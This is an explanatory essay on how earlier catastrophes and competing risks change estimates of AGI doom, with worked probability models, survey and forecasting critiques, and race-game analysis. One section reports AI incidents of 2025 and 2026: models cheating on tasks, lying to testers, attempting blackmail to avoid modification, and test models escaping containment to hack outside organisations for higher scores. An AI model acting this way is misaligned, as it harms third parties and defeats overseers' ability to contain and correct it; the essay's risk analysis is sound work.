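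In a hypothetical set of 1,000 futures, the earlier catastrophe happens in 50 and people build AGI in the other 950. AGI causes doom in 285 of those 950, which is 28.5% of all the futures but 30% of the futures with AGI. Without the earlier catastrophe, 15 of the 50 lost futures would have ended in AGI doom and 35 would have gone well. The catastrophe removes bad and good futures in the same proportion as the rest of the set, so the risk among the futures with AGI stays at 30%.

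The fall from 30% to 28.5% is not good news. If the earlier catastrophe is itself existential, humanity loses its future in 50 + 285 = 335 cases out of 1,000, so total existential risk has risen from 30% to 33.5%. In general,

total existential risk = c + (1 − c) × d

When d is 30%, each percentage point added to c lowers the risk of AGI doom by 0.3 points and raises the total risk by 0.7 points. The table shows the effect of making the earlier catastrophe more likely.

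| Chance of earlier catastrophe (c) | AGI is built | Conditional risk (d) | Unconditional risk | Total existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 30% | 28.5% | 33.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 30% | 24% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 65% |

In the last row the risk of AGI doom has halved, but humanity is more than twice as likely to lose its future.

The total would fall only if the catastrophe prevented AGI without being existential. For example, a pandemic might kill a billion people and frighten the survivors into banning AGI forever, and humanity might then flourish in other ways. Total existential risk would then be 28.5%. But Cappelen and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that such a ban could last.

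Toby Ord's figures imply a c of roughly 5%, since they leave about 7% for causes other than AI, and some of that 7% would come after AGI. The 2022 superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes implies a much smaller c, unless they thought a permanent collapse with survivors was much more likely than extinction.

### A catastrophe that might happen and one that has

The 28.5% is a forecast by someone who doesn't know whether the earlier catastrophe will happen. If it happens and permanently prevents AGI, the risk of AGI doom falls to zero. If the danger passes, the risk returns to 30%. The forecast is the average of these two risks, weighted by their probabilities: 5% × 0 + 95% × 30% = 28.5%.

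So a catastrophe would lower the risk of AGI doom by 28.5 percentage points if it happened, but the possibility of one lowers it by only 1.5. A nuclear war might make AGI doom far less likely, but that possibility should lower today's estimate only slightly, because the war probably won't happen.

By the same reasoning, good news can raise the estimate of AGI doom. Suppose the whole 5% risk of an earlier catastrophe came from a standoff between two nuclear powers, and a treaty has just ended it. A forecaster should now raise her estimate of AGI doom from 28.5% to 30%, even though no AI system has changed, and lower her estimate of total existential risk from 33.5% to 30%. Someone who followed only the AGI estimate would wrongly conclude that the treaty had made the world more dangerous.

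### How soon AGI arrives

The value of c, treated so far as a single number, depends on how long it takes to build AGI. A civilisation that builds AGI in three years has little time to destroy itself first.

A hazard rate measures how likely something is to happen in each period, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, uses hazards to describe an irreversible loss of control over AI, but the same arithmetic applies to any danger. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability that the event happens within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is less than 12% because each month's hazard applies only if the event hasn't already happened.

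Now let a be the yearly hazard for AGI and h the yearly hazard for a catastrophe that would permanently prevent it, and assume that neither changes over time. At any moment before either has happened, the odds that the next event is AGI rather than the catastrophe are a to h. So

P(AGI comes first) = a / (a + h)

To check this, we start with the chance that neither has happened by time t, which is e^(−(a+h)t). Multiplying it by a and integrating over all future times, from zero to infinity, gives a/(a + h).

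Suppose the rate of an earlier catastrophe, h, is 1% a year. If the rate at which AGI arrives, a, is 20% a year, AGI comes first with probability 20/21, or about 95%. If a is only 2% a year, the probability is 2/3, or about 67%. If both forecasters put the risk conditional on AGI arriving, d, at 30%, the unconditional risk is 28.6% for the one who expects AGI soon and 20% for the one who expects it late.

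A 1% yearly hazard is very pessimistic, though, because it implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. In January 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 29% chance that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon in war before 2050. That is about 1.3% a year, and most such detonations would not end AI research forever. Ord's figures imply a 7% risk per century, or only about 0.07% a year. The table compares the two hazards, holding d at 30%.

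| Yearly hazard for AGI | Median wait for AGI if nothing prevents it | AGI comes first if h = 1% | Unconditional risk if h = 1% | AGI comes first if h = 0.07% | Unconditional risk if h = 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 14 months | 98.3% | 29.5% | 99.9% | 30.0% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 95.2% | 28.6% | 99.7% | 29.9% |
| 2% | 35 years | 66.7% | 20.0% | 96.6% | 29.0% |

The first row uses the middle of the range of probabilities that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for AI better than top experts arriving before 2028. That is a 50% chance within 14 months, or a hazard of about 59% a year. If their forecast is even roughly right, the possibility of an earlier catastrophe barely changes the risk of AGI doom, whatever the value of h. Their forecast leaves out a long deliberate slowdown, which would make a lower row of the table apply.

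Real hazards aren't constant, and the one for AGI has probably been rising, but the results don't depend much on this. If AGI were certain to take exactly 35 years, the chance of reaching it with h at 1% would be e^(−0.35), or about 70%, compared with 67% in the table.

### What statisticians know about competing risks

Medical statisticians have long dealt with this kind of problem. If more people died in car crashes, fewer would live long enough to die of cancer, even if doctors had become no better at treating it. They call car crashes and cancer competing risks, because someone who dies of one can't die of the other.

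Statisticians distinguish between crude and net probabilities. The crude probability of dying of cancer is the chance that cancer kills you in the real world, where something else might kill you first. The net probability is the chance that cancer would kill you if nothing else could. With a at 2% and h at 1%, the net probability of AGI within 50 years is 63%, but the crude probability is only 52%, because in some futures the catastrophe happens before AGI.

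The unconditional risk of AGI doom is a crude probability. The matching net probability is the chance of AGI doom if no other catastrophe could happen. In the basic calculation, it equals the conditional risk because people are certain to build AGI if no catastrophe stops them. The two would differ if, for example, there were a 20% chance that AGI was technically impossible. The net probability of doom would then be 80% × 30%, or 24%, while the conditional risk would still be 30%.

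Some published forecasts are conditional on no earlier catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey, led by Katja Grace, in which researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming that science continued "without major negative disruption". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast is now old, but it can illustrate how to convert a conditional probability into an unconditional one. Suppose that such machines had the same chance of arriving each year if they hadn't already, and that a catastrophe that would prevent them had a 1% chance of happening each year. The 50% would then become about 45%.

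This conversion treats the two hazards as independent, but no amount of data on which event came first can show whether they are. Tsiatis (1975) proved this for causes of death in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. In the proof, each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which it would kill someone if it were the only cause. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and the cause it belongs to. Even if they knew the crude probabilities perfectly, from an unlimited number of patients, they could always construct a set of independent survival times that fitted the data exactly, however closely related the true times were.

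He gave an example with two invented diseases. In one version, people who would survive the first disease for a long time tend to die early from the second. If only the first disease existed, 67% of people would live to the age of 4 (in arbitrary units). A statistician who assumed the two diseases were independent, but made no other mistakes, would calculate 30%. That model would still match the observed deaths perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the diseases are independent.

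*Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, a set of notes on a later paper about the problem, credits the statistician Cox with the same result in 1959. That result made some people suspicious of potential survival times altogether. *Understanding competing risks* mentions the complaint that these times are hypothetical, since nobody can observe them. A woman who died in a car crash has no recorded date on which cancer would have killed her. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* warns about a related shortcut, in which researchers estimate the hazard of one cause by treating people who die of another as if they had left the study. This gives the right hazard in the world as it is, but it doesn't show what would happen if the other cause disappeared.

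Forecasters of AGI have much less evidence than these researchers, because they can study only one civilisation, and it has neither built AGI nor suffered a catastrophe that would prevent it. If they could watch a thousand civilisations like ours, they would see how often AGI caused doom in those that built it, but still not how often it would have done so in those that destroyed themselves first. They would have to guess this from what they knew about politics and technology. Tsiatis similarly thought that a realistic treatment of competing risks in disease would need a closer study of the biology.

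### Alice and the missing late arrivals

In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues against asking for the date of AGI "conditional on no other catastrophe happening first". People often ask this to leave other disasters out of a forecast, but he argues that most of them want to know what would happen if other catastrophes were magically impossible, which is a different question.

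His example is a forecaster called Alice. If she ignores nuclear war, she thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years, so her median is 50 years. If she ignores AGI, she thinks an extinction-level nuclear war is equally likely at any time in the same period. The two dates are independent, and whichever comes first prevents the other.

Alice's median date for AGI is earlier if it is conditional on no war happening first. War comes first in only a tenth of the futures in which AGI would have arrived in year 10, but in nine-tenths of those in which it would have arrived in year 90. The condition excludes every future in which war comes first, and in most of those AGI would have arrived late.

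Garrabrant gives the new median as 33 years, but this is actually the mean. The median is about 29 years. The chance that neither event has happened by year t is (1 − t/100)², since each has a 1 − t/100 chance of not having happened and they are independent. AGI and war are equally likely to come first, however long the wait, so this is also the chance that AGI is still to come at year t in the futures where it beats the war. At the median m, that chance is one half:

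(1 − m/100)² = 1/2

m = 100 × (1 − √(1/2)) ≈ 29.3 years

The mean is the area under the same curve, the integral of (1 − t/100)² from 0 to 100, which is 100/3, or about 33.3 years. The mistake doesn't weaken Garrabrant's argument, and if anything the correct median makes it slightly stronger.

A commenter on the post gives the example of predicting when someone will walk on another planet. Suppose you expect it to happen in 50 years, unless some bad event delays it. The worse you imagine the event to be, the later your estimate should get. But once the event is bad enough to count as a catastrophe, a question that excludes catastrophes also excludes every future in which the event happens, so your estimate suddenly gets earlier.

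Garrabrant suggests a replacement. We pick one of Alice's futures at random. If it ends in war in year 40, we swap it for another in which nothing has happened by then, and we keep swapping until we reach one that ends in AGI. Alice's median is then 50 years again. Another commenter objects that it isn't clear what this procedure measures if the dates of war and AGI are related in some further way, for instance because both depend on the pace of technology. The objection is right, and it is Tsiatis's problem again, because the procedure recovers the date Alice would give in a world without war only if the two dates are independent. The commenter suggests asking Alice directly what she would predict if nothing else could go wrong, which is simpler and probably better.

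Survey questions need to specify how to treat an earlier catastrophe, because the same beliefs can produce very different answers. The forecaster with annual hazards of 2% for AGI and 1% for catastrophe should put the probability of AGI within 50 years at 52% if she allows for a catastrophe happening first, 63% if she assumes catastrophes are impossible, and 78% if she conditions on AGI coming first.

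### Derailment and the "AGI by 2043" estimate

A well-known 2023 estimate put the chance of "transformative" AGI by 2043, meaning AI that could do nearly all human work cheaply and on a large scale, at 0.4%. Critics disputed how it accounted for disasters that might happen before AGI. AI has since advanced much faster than the estimate would suggest, but the dispute is still useful.

The forecasters multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. The first five were technical and industrial, such as finding better algorithms and making enough chips, and the forecasters gave about a 1% chance that all five would happen. Each of the other five was avoiding one kind of "derailment", such as war, regulation, a pandemic or an economic depression. They put the chance of avoiding all five at 38%, which left a 62% chance that at least one of them would derail AGI.

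One critic argued that 62% was far too high because the forecasters had confused two ways of ordering the steps. If the steps are in order of time, derailment can only come after the first five. Someone who thinks those five have a 1% chance of being finished by 2043 should expect that, if people finish them in time, they will finish just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a war or a pandemic to interfere.

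Alternatively, the first five steps could describe a world that would reach AGI by 2043 if nothing went wrong. A pandemic in 2025 could then count as a derailment. The critic thought this reading was inconsistent with the rest of the estimate, because the forecasters sometimes assumed AGI already existed when they judged how likely the disasters were. For example, they considered pandemics that people might create with AGI's help.

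The forecasters replied that they had meant the second version, a world on track for transformative AGI. They added that less capable AGI would probably exist in most such worlds well before the transformative kind, so it could contribute to the disasters. This position is coherent, but it requires each derailment figure to describe a world that is on track, and some of theirs probably didn't. Much of their estimate for war depended on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. If other countries had built enough factories to satisfy the fifth step, a war over Taiwan would do much less damage to AI. The forecasters accepted that they might have relied too heavily on today's pattern of chip production.

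The critic also pointed out that extreme events can speed up AGI, since a government might respond to a war, for instance, by spending heavily on AI. He imagined three such events, each with a 5% chance of putting the world on track for AGI by 2043, which raised the overall estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. He admitted that it would be hard for such events to bring AGI by 2043 if it were otherwise decades away, so the 14% is better understood as an illustration of a problem with the method than as a forecast.

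In (1 − c) × d, c should cover only the time before AGI would otherwise have arrived. A yearly risk that gives a 62% chance of derailment over twenty years gives only about 21% over five. The adjustment should apply only to a forecast that doesn't already allow for catastrophe, such as the one from Grace's survey. If a forecaster's 80% chance of AGI already allows for nuclear war, multiplying it by 95% counts the war twice.

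### What the result assumes

The basic result assumes permanence, independence and a constant d. Permanence means that the earlier catastrophe rules out AGI for good. If survivors could rebuild and try again, c should count only the catastrophes after which nobody ever builds AGI. Independence means that AGI would have been just as dangerous in the futures that the catastrophe removes as in the others. This might not hold if the governments most likely to start a nuclear war were also the most reckless with AI.

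The third assumption is that d stays the same however long AGI takes. Suppose that in Alice's world AGI has a 40% chance of causing doom if it arrives in the first 50 years, and a 20% chance if it arrives later, because researchers have had more time to make it safe. If war were impossible, early and late arrivals would be equally likely and the risk would be 30%. But war is more likely to prevent a late arrival than an early one, so in 75% of the futures where AGI comes before war, it arrives in the first 50 years. The threat of war therefore raises the conditional risk to 75% × 40% + 25% × 20%, or 35%, without making any particular AGI more dangerous.

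Delaying AGI may also be worthwhile, but only if d falls fast enough to make up for the danger of waiting. With d at 30%, humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding doom once it builds AGI. A year's wait with h at 1% loses about one-hundredth of that, or 0.7 percentage points, so d has to fall by more than 0.7 points a year for the delay to help. If a year of safety research cut d from 30% to 29%, waiting would raise the chance of survival only from 70% to about 70.3%. With h at 0.07%, a fall of 0.05 points would be enough to justify the wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that a pause stops the danger of training stronger models but not the danger from models already in use, so the hazard during the wait should include existing AI.

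## When an earlier disaster does change how dangerous AGI would be

Most disasters wouldn't permanently stop people from building AGI. After a limited nuclear war, a bad pandemic or a large AI accident, most of the world's factories, universities and data centres might still be working, and companies would go back to developing AI. But they might build AGI later, more carefully or in a more hostile world, so the risk from AGI after such a disaster could be higher or lower than it would otherwise have been. Forecasters might also learn something from the disaster about how dangerous AGI already was.

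The conditional risk can also depend on catastrophes that would prevent AGI altogether, even if they never happen.

### Why AGI would tend to come early

If AGI gets safer the longer people have to prepare, the threat of a catastrophe that would prevent AGI raises the risk conditional on AGI being built, because in most of the futures where people do build it, they build it early. Garrabrant's forecaster Alice thinks AGI and an extinction-level nuclear war are each equally likely to happen at any time in the next 100 years, and her forecast can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose AGI built today would have a 50% chance of causing doom, and safety research lowers this by one percentage point a year until it reaches zero in year 50. If war were impossible, AGI would be equally likely to arrive in the first 50 years, when the risk averages 25%, or in the last 50, when there is no risk,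 so the overall risk would be 12.5%.

Now suppose war prevents AGI if war comes first. If u is the time in centuries, the risk from AGI built at that time is 0.5 − u, and the chance that war hasn't happened yet is 1 − u. The unconditional risk is the integral of (0.5 − u)(1 − u) from u = 0 to u = 0.5, which is about 0.104, or 10.4%. AGI comes first in half of Alice's futures, so the risk conditional on AGI coming first is twice as high, 20.8%.

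The threat of war therefore lowers the unconditional risk from 12.5% to 10.4% and raises the conditional risk from 12.5% to 20.8%. The effect is this large only because Alice thinks war is as likely as AGI. If AGI had a hazard of 20% a year and war a hazard of 1%, the same falling risk would give a conditional risk of 45.2%, compared with 45.0% if war were impossible, so anyone who expects AGI within a few years can mostly ignore this effect. If AGI's hazard were only 2% a year, the threat of war would raise the conditional risk from 18.4% to 24.1%.

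It would also reverse if AGI became more dangerous over time, perhaps because competition between developers intensified. If Alice's risk started at zero and rose by one point a year to 50%, the threat of war would lower the conditional risk from 37.5% to 29.2%.

### Delay and stockpiled hardware

A disaster that delays AGI lowers the conditional risk if researchers use the extra years to make AGI safer. Whether they can do so depends on what the disaster interrupts.

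If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories but didn't spread, companies would struggle to train much larger models. Researchers could still study existing ones, so safety research might advance for several years while AI improved slowly. A pandemic that closed every laboratory for two years would reduce the danger from AGI much less, because AGI would arrive two years later with about the same amount of safety research done.

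A delay could even be harmful if AI development stopped but chip production didn't. Suppose governments respond to an accident by banning large training runs for six years, during which the price of computing power halves every two years. When the ban ends, a company can buy eight times as much computing power for the same money. It might make years' worth of progress in a few months, and researchers would have little time to find the problems in one model before the next arrived. People call this unused computing power a hardware overhang.

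The overhang would probably be smaller than this example suggests. Chip companies build factories because they expect customers, and a long ban would drive many customers away. Governments could also raise the limit on training runs in steps instead of removing it overnight. An overhang is a good reason to worry about how a delay ends, but it would usually cancel only part of the delay's benefit.

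### When accidents change policy

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that leads people to take greater precautions. It lowers the conditional risk if those precautions work and last until somebody builds AGI. However, many incidents that ought to be warning shots lead to no such precautions.

According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident might persuade humanity to ban more powerful AI only if it were fairly large, AI were clearly the cause, and the system had no easy fix. If an AI killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely ban the technology, but an accident that large is much less likely than a small one. An accident could also help rivals agree on what to ban by drawing everyone's attention to one dangerous capability.

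Nuclear accidents suggest that a larger disaster does not always bring a stronger political response. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 injured nobody and led to no treaty, but American companies cancelled many planned reactors, and regulators approved no new ones until 2012. After the Chernobyl explosion spread fallout across Europe in 1986, governments agreed on two binding treaties within five months. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding international plan.

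Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and its source was obvious. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, so countries could negotiate without first creating a new organisation. But the treaties that followed dealt only with warning other countries about accidents and helping afterwards, and didn't limit how many reactors anyone could build.

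The record on pandemics is worse. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the global agreement that followed took over three years to negotiate, doesn't include the United States and has no direct means of enforcement. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for two MIRI researchers' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the pandemic didn't lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Scientists have disagreed about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, but even a small chance that it did seems reason enough to stop the riskiest work.

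A commenter on the forum post *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* replies that COVID-19 doesn't prove governments are hopeless, since they have acted strongly against other threats. Three Mile Island supports this point, because a mild accident there led to strong action. But Cappelen and colleagues note that no country has given up cars, even though air pollution kills about seven million people a year and car accidents kill over a million. People are used to these deaths and find cars useful, and they may feel the same way about AI once it is part of their jobs and daily lives.

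### The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

By August 2025, AI models had cheated on programming tasks, lied to their testers and, in laboratory experiments, tried to blackmail people to avoid being modified. If Anyone Builds It describes humanity's response as "a collective shrug". Most of this behaviour was easy to dismiss because it happened only sometimes and in artificial tests.

A more serious incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find information that would improve their scores. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate damage was limited but that a similar breach at a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed several kinds of misaligned behaviour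 (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests.

These incidents prompted responses from OpenAI and from government. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026, Associated Press) records that in late September OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries.

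The White House published an AI safety accord that six companies signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was practising on a copy of the form, and when the copy failed to load, it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling them. Under the guidance, which also covers near-misses, companies should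 find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

These measures could make AGI a little safer. Researchers would have real failures to study, and they could use records of near-misses to learn which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. But none of the measures sets a binding limit on the capability of the models companies build, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6.2 models.

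Even the reporting rules are weak. Booth explains that laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below their threshold, and European rules don't require an independent investigation. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report at the end of November. Dempsey calls the aftermath a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, but so far it has produced more investigations than binding rules.

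This is roughly what one would expect from Cappelen and colleagues' conditions. The breach killed nobody, and people disagree about its cause. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should concentrate on management's decisions, not on the supposedly rogue AI. The disagreement matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If OpenAI was careless, it needs better security, but if nobody can reliably contain models this capable, the safest response may be not to build stronger ones. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to fix the flaws its models use to escape, but can't fix everything a creative AI might exploit.

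A larger disaster might also teach people the wrong lesson. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could survive, so any clear disaster would probably come from weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a plague, companies might say the real danger was misuse and they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

The same page gives an odd reason for hope. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Politicians who already wanted to restrict superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. As with Chernobyl, a lot would depend on what people had prepared beforehand.

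### War and the race to build AGI

A war between great powers would probably raise the conditional risk, provided it left them able to build AGI. Each side would want to improve its weapons and code-breaking quickly, and neither would let the other inspect its laboratories. Engineers built ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, and a modern war could similarly speed up AI. Governments also gain much more power over industry in wartime, which they could use to make companies careful, but a government that feared defeat would be more likely to tell them to hurry.

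Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical reason why fear of disaster might not slow such a race. A simplified version has two countries, each of which can build AGI first or let the other do so. The AGI causes a catastrophe with probability p, whoever builds it. If it doesn't, the winner gets a prize W and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each country D. The payoffs are:

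building first: (1 − p)W − pD

coming second: −pD

The expected loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Suppose p is 20%, W is 100 and D is 1,000. Building first is worth 80 − 200 = −120, and coming second is worth −200. Both countries race, although each would get zero, a better result, if neither built AGI. If an accident then convinced them that p was 60%, building first would be worth −560 and coming second −600, so they would still race. Tan concludes that non-existential disasters will not slow the race.

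The cancellation holds only if the risk is the same whoever wins. If the other country were more careful and its AGI had only a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, coming second would be worth −100, which is better than −120, so a cautious government would let its rival go first. But each side in a war is likely to think the other is more reckless, and in that case a bigger catastrophe gives each a stronger reason to race.

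The countries might also agree to stop. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first. That model covers the period before the race begins, while Tan's covers a race already under way. An accident is therefore more likely to help if it comes early, when the rivals can still negotiate. Real developers are also less single-minded than the ones in Tan's model, since OpenAI paused its training in September despite having strong competitors. But the pause was short, and a government at war might not have allowed it.

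War wouldn't always make the race worse. One side might win so completely that it no longer had a rival, and it could then develop AGI without rushing. But a government that had just conquered its enemies would control AGI, which might increase the danger of a permanent tyranny.

### What a disaster would teach forecasters

If a misaligned AI caused a disaster, forecasters should raise their estimate of the conditional risk, because the disaster would be evidence that AI is hard to control. Precautions taken afterwards could lower the risk, so forecasters should estimate the two effects separately.

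Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard and a 60% chance that it is easy. She puts d, the conditional risk, at 60% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy, so her overall estimate is 40% × 60% + 60% × 10%, or 30%. She also thinks the chance that a misaligned AI causes a major disaster before AGI is 30% if alignment is hard and 10% if it is easy.

Then the disaster happens. By Bayes' rule, the probability that alignment is hard is now

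(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.18 = 2/3

Her estimate of d rises to 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10%, or about 43%. If the disaster leads to precautions that cut the risk by a quarter, d falls to 32.5%, which is still above the original 30%. The precautions would have to cut the risk by about 31% to bring d back to 30%.

The precautions have still made humanity safer, since the risk would have been 43% without them. The forecaster's original estimate of 30% was too low for the world she turned out to live in.

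If no such disaster happens before AGI, she should lower her estimate only slightly, from 30% to about 27%, because she already expected not to see one.

The size of the change depends on how much more likely the disaster was if alignment is hard than if it is easy. If poor security would have made the disaster almost as likely with easy alignment, say 25% instead of 10%, her estimate would rise only to about 32%. So Nguyen and colleagues' argument about OpenAI's management matters to forecasters as well as to courts. Carelessness is still worrying, because a company that is careless with today's models may also be careless with AGI.

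An incident should change people's minds less if they already knew about the problem. The OpenAI employee told Booth that similar incidents had been happening inside the company for a while, so the Hugging Face breach was probably much less surprising to staff than to the public.

Forecasters would learn less about alignment from other disasters. If a terrorist used an obedient AI to design a virus, the attack would be little evidence about whether AGI would follow orders, but forecasters should raise their estimate of the danger from people who misuse AGI. A natural pandemic would provide no evidence about alignment or misuse, though governments' response to it might show how well they would handle an AI emergency.

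### Rivalry as a common cause

The same cause could make both nuclear war and AGI doom more likely. A comment on *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* suggests military conflict as one such cause, because it raises the risk of nuclear war and gives governments a motive to develop AGI. The comment traces military conflict back to climate change. Drought in Syria contributed to a rebellion and then a civil war, which drew in Russia, Iran and the United States.

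Common causes have a surprising effect on the conditional risk. Suppose the world is equally likely to be tense or calm, with these invented risks:

| World | Chance of nuclear war before AGI | Chance of doom if AGI is built |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 20% | 40% |
| Calm | 2% | 20% |

If the war would permanently prevent AGI, it removes more tense futures than calm ones. Of every 100 futures, 89 still contain AGI, and 40 of those are tense. The conditional risk is then 29%, compared with 30% if war were impossible. The possibility of war lowers the conditional risk slightly because the tense world is more likely both to have a war and to build AGI recklessly.

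If the war leaves industry intact, forecasters should draw the opposite conclusion once it has happened. About 91% of wars in this example happen in the tense world, so the risk from any later AGI is about 38%. This holds even if the war itself doesn't make AGI more dangerous, because the war is evidence that the world was already tense.

A common cause also affects how much preventing a war would reduce the risk from AGI. If better missile defences or luck prevented the war but the countries remained just as hostile, the tense world's 40% risk from AGI would stay the same. If the two governments settled their quarrel, they would reduce both the risk of war and the risk from AGI.

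### Could a disaster make humanity safer?

Those who worry about existential risk have long discussed the grim possibility that a nuclear war, or another catastrophe that humanity survived, would make extinction less likely overall because people would have more time to think about dangerous technologies before building them.

A disaster that delays AGI reduces total existential risk only if the extra time removes more risk than the disaster adds. Suppose AGI would otherwise have a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a war that delays it for five years has a 5% chance of causing one itself. The war then reduces total risk only if it brings the risk from AGI below about 26%, since 5% + 95% × 26.3% ≈ 30%.

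If safety research continued at full speed and lowered the risk from AGI by one percentage point a year, the five-year delay would bring that risk down to 25%. Total existential risk would then be 28.75%, a small improvement. But a war would probably disrupt the research. At half speed, the risk from AGI would fall only to 27.5%, and total existential risk would rise to about 31%. Even if research continued at full speed, the total would be nearly 32% if the war added three points to the risk from AGI by making governments more hostile.

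So the claim is probably wrong about nuclear war. It is more plausible for an AI accident that does limited damage, because such an accident has almost no chance of ending humanity by itself, and even modest precautions would be a net gain if they lasted. The incidents of 2026 show how hard it is to get lasting precautions. If humanity mainly needs time, governments could gain it without a war by agreeing to slow AI development.

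## Catastrophes that civilisation survives, and facing AGI again

Few catastrophes would permanently stop people from building AGI. A nuclear war could destroy every large city and still leave millions of survivors. Their descendants might rebuild industry, reinvent the computer and eventually face the danger from AGI themselves. A setback like this, which reverses technological progress without ending civilisation, mostly postpones AGI doom instead of preventing it.

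### The arithmetic of postponement

Let c now be the chance of a setback before AGI, and r the chance that civilisation recovers and builds AGI after all. The conditional risk is d if AGI arrives without a setback and d2 if it arrives after one. If there is at most one setback and nothing else prevents AGI,

lifetime risk of AGI doom = (1 − c) × d + c × r × d2

Suppose c is 10%, d and d2 are both 30%, and r is 95%. The futures without a setback contribute 90% × 30%, or 27%. The futures in which people rebuild and try again contribute 10% × 95% × 30%, or 2.85%. The lifetime risk is therefore about 29.9%, compared with 30% if there were no threat of a setback. The threat lowers the risk from the first attempt by three percentage points, but the second attempt adds nearly all of that back.

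There is also a 0.5% chance of a setback from which civilisation never recovers. If that counts as an existential catastrophe, total existential risk is 30.35%, slightly more than it would be if setbacks were impossible.

A rebuilt civilisation could suffer another setback before it reached AGI. If every attempt has the same c, r and d, the lifetime risk R at the start of any attempt is (1 − c)d + crR, because a recovery puts people back at the start. Solving for R gives

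R = (1 − c)d / (1 − cr)

With the same figures, R is 29.8%. Even if half of all attempts ended in a setback, R would be 28.6%, because a civilisation that usually recovers will almost always reach AGI eventually. A 50% chance of a catastrophe that permanently ruled out AGI would cut R to 15%.

Forecasts with an end date can miss all of this. If rebuilding would take centuries, someone estimating the chance of AGI doom by 2100 should leave out the second attempt and answer 27%. That figure would be correct, but a reader could easily mistake the delay for a lasting reduction in risk.

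### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Humanity can face AGI again after a catastrophe only if some people survive. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered three hypothetical catastrophes. In the mildest, half the world's people die but the roads, buildings and climate are unharmed. In the second, 90% die and a nuclear winter follows. In the third, 99.99% die, leaving about 800,000 people. She thinks extinction within a generation would be exceedingly unlikely in the first case, very unlikely in the second and fairly unlikely in the third. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

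Leftover food and supplies would give the survivors time to learn to feed themselves. In the mildest case, they would have between a year and a decade. They could still fail, as the Franklin expedition did in the Arctic, where more than 100 of its members slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food.

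Survivors would also be scattered, so a drought in one place wouldn't kill them all. Suppose eight million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, but a worldwide nuclear winter would hurt many of them at once. If the groups were linked so closely that they behaved like only eight independent ones, the chance of extinction would be 92%.

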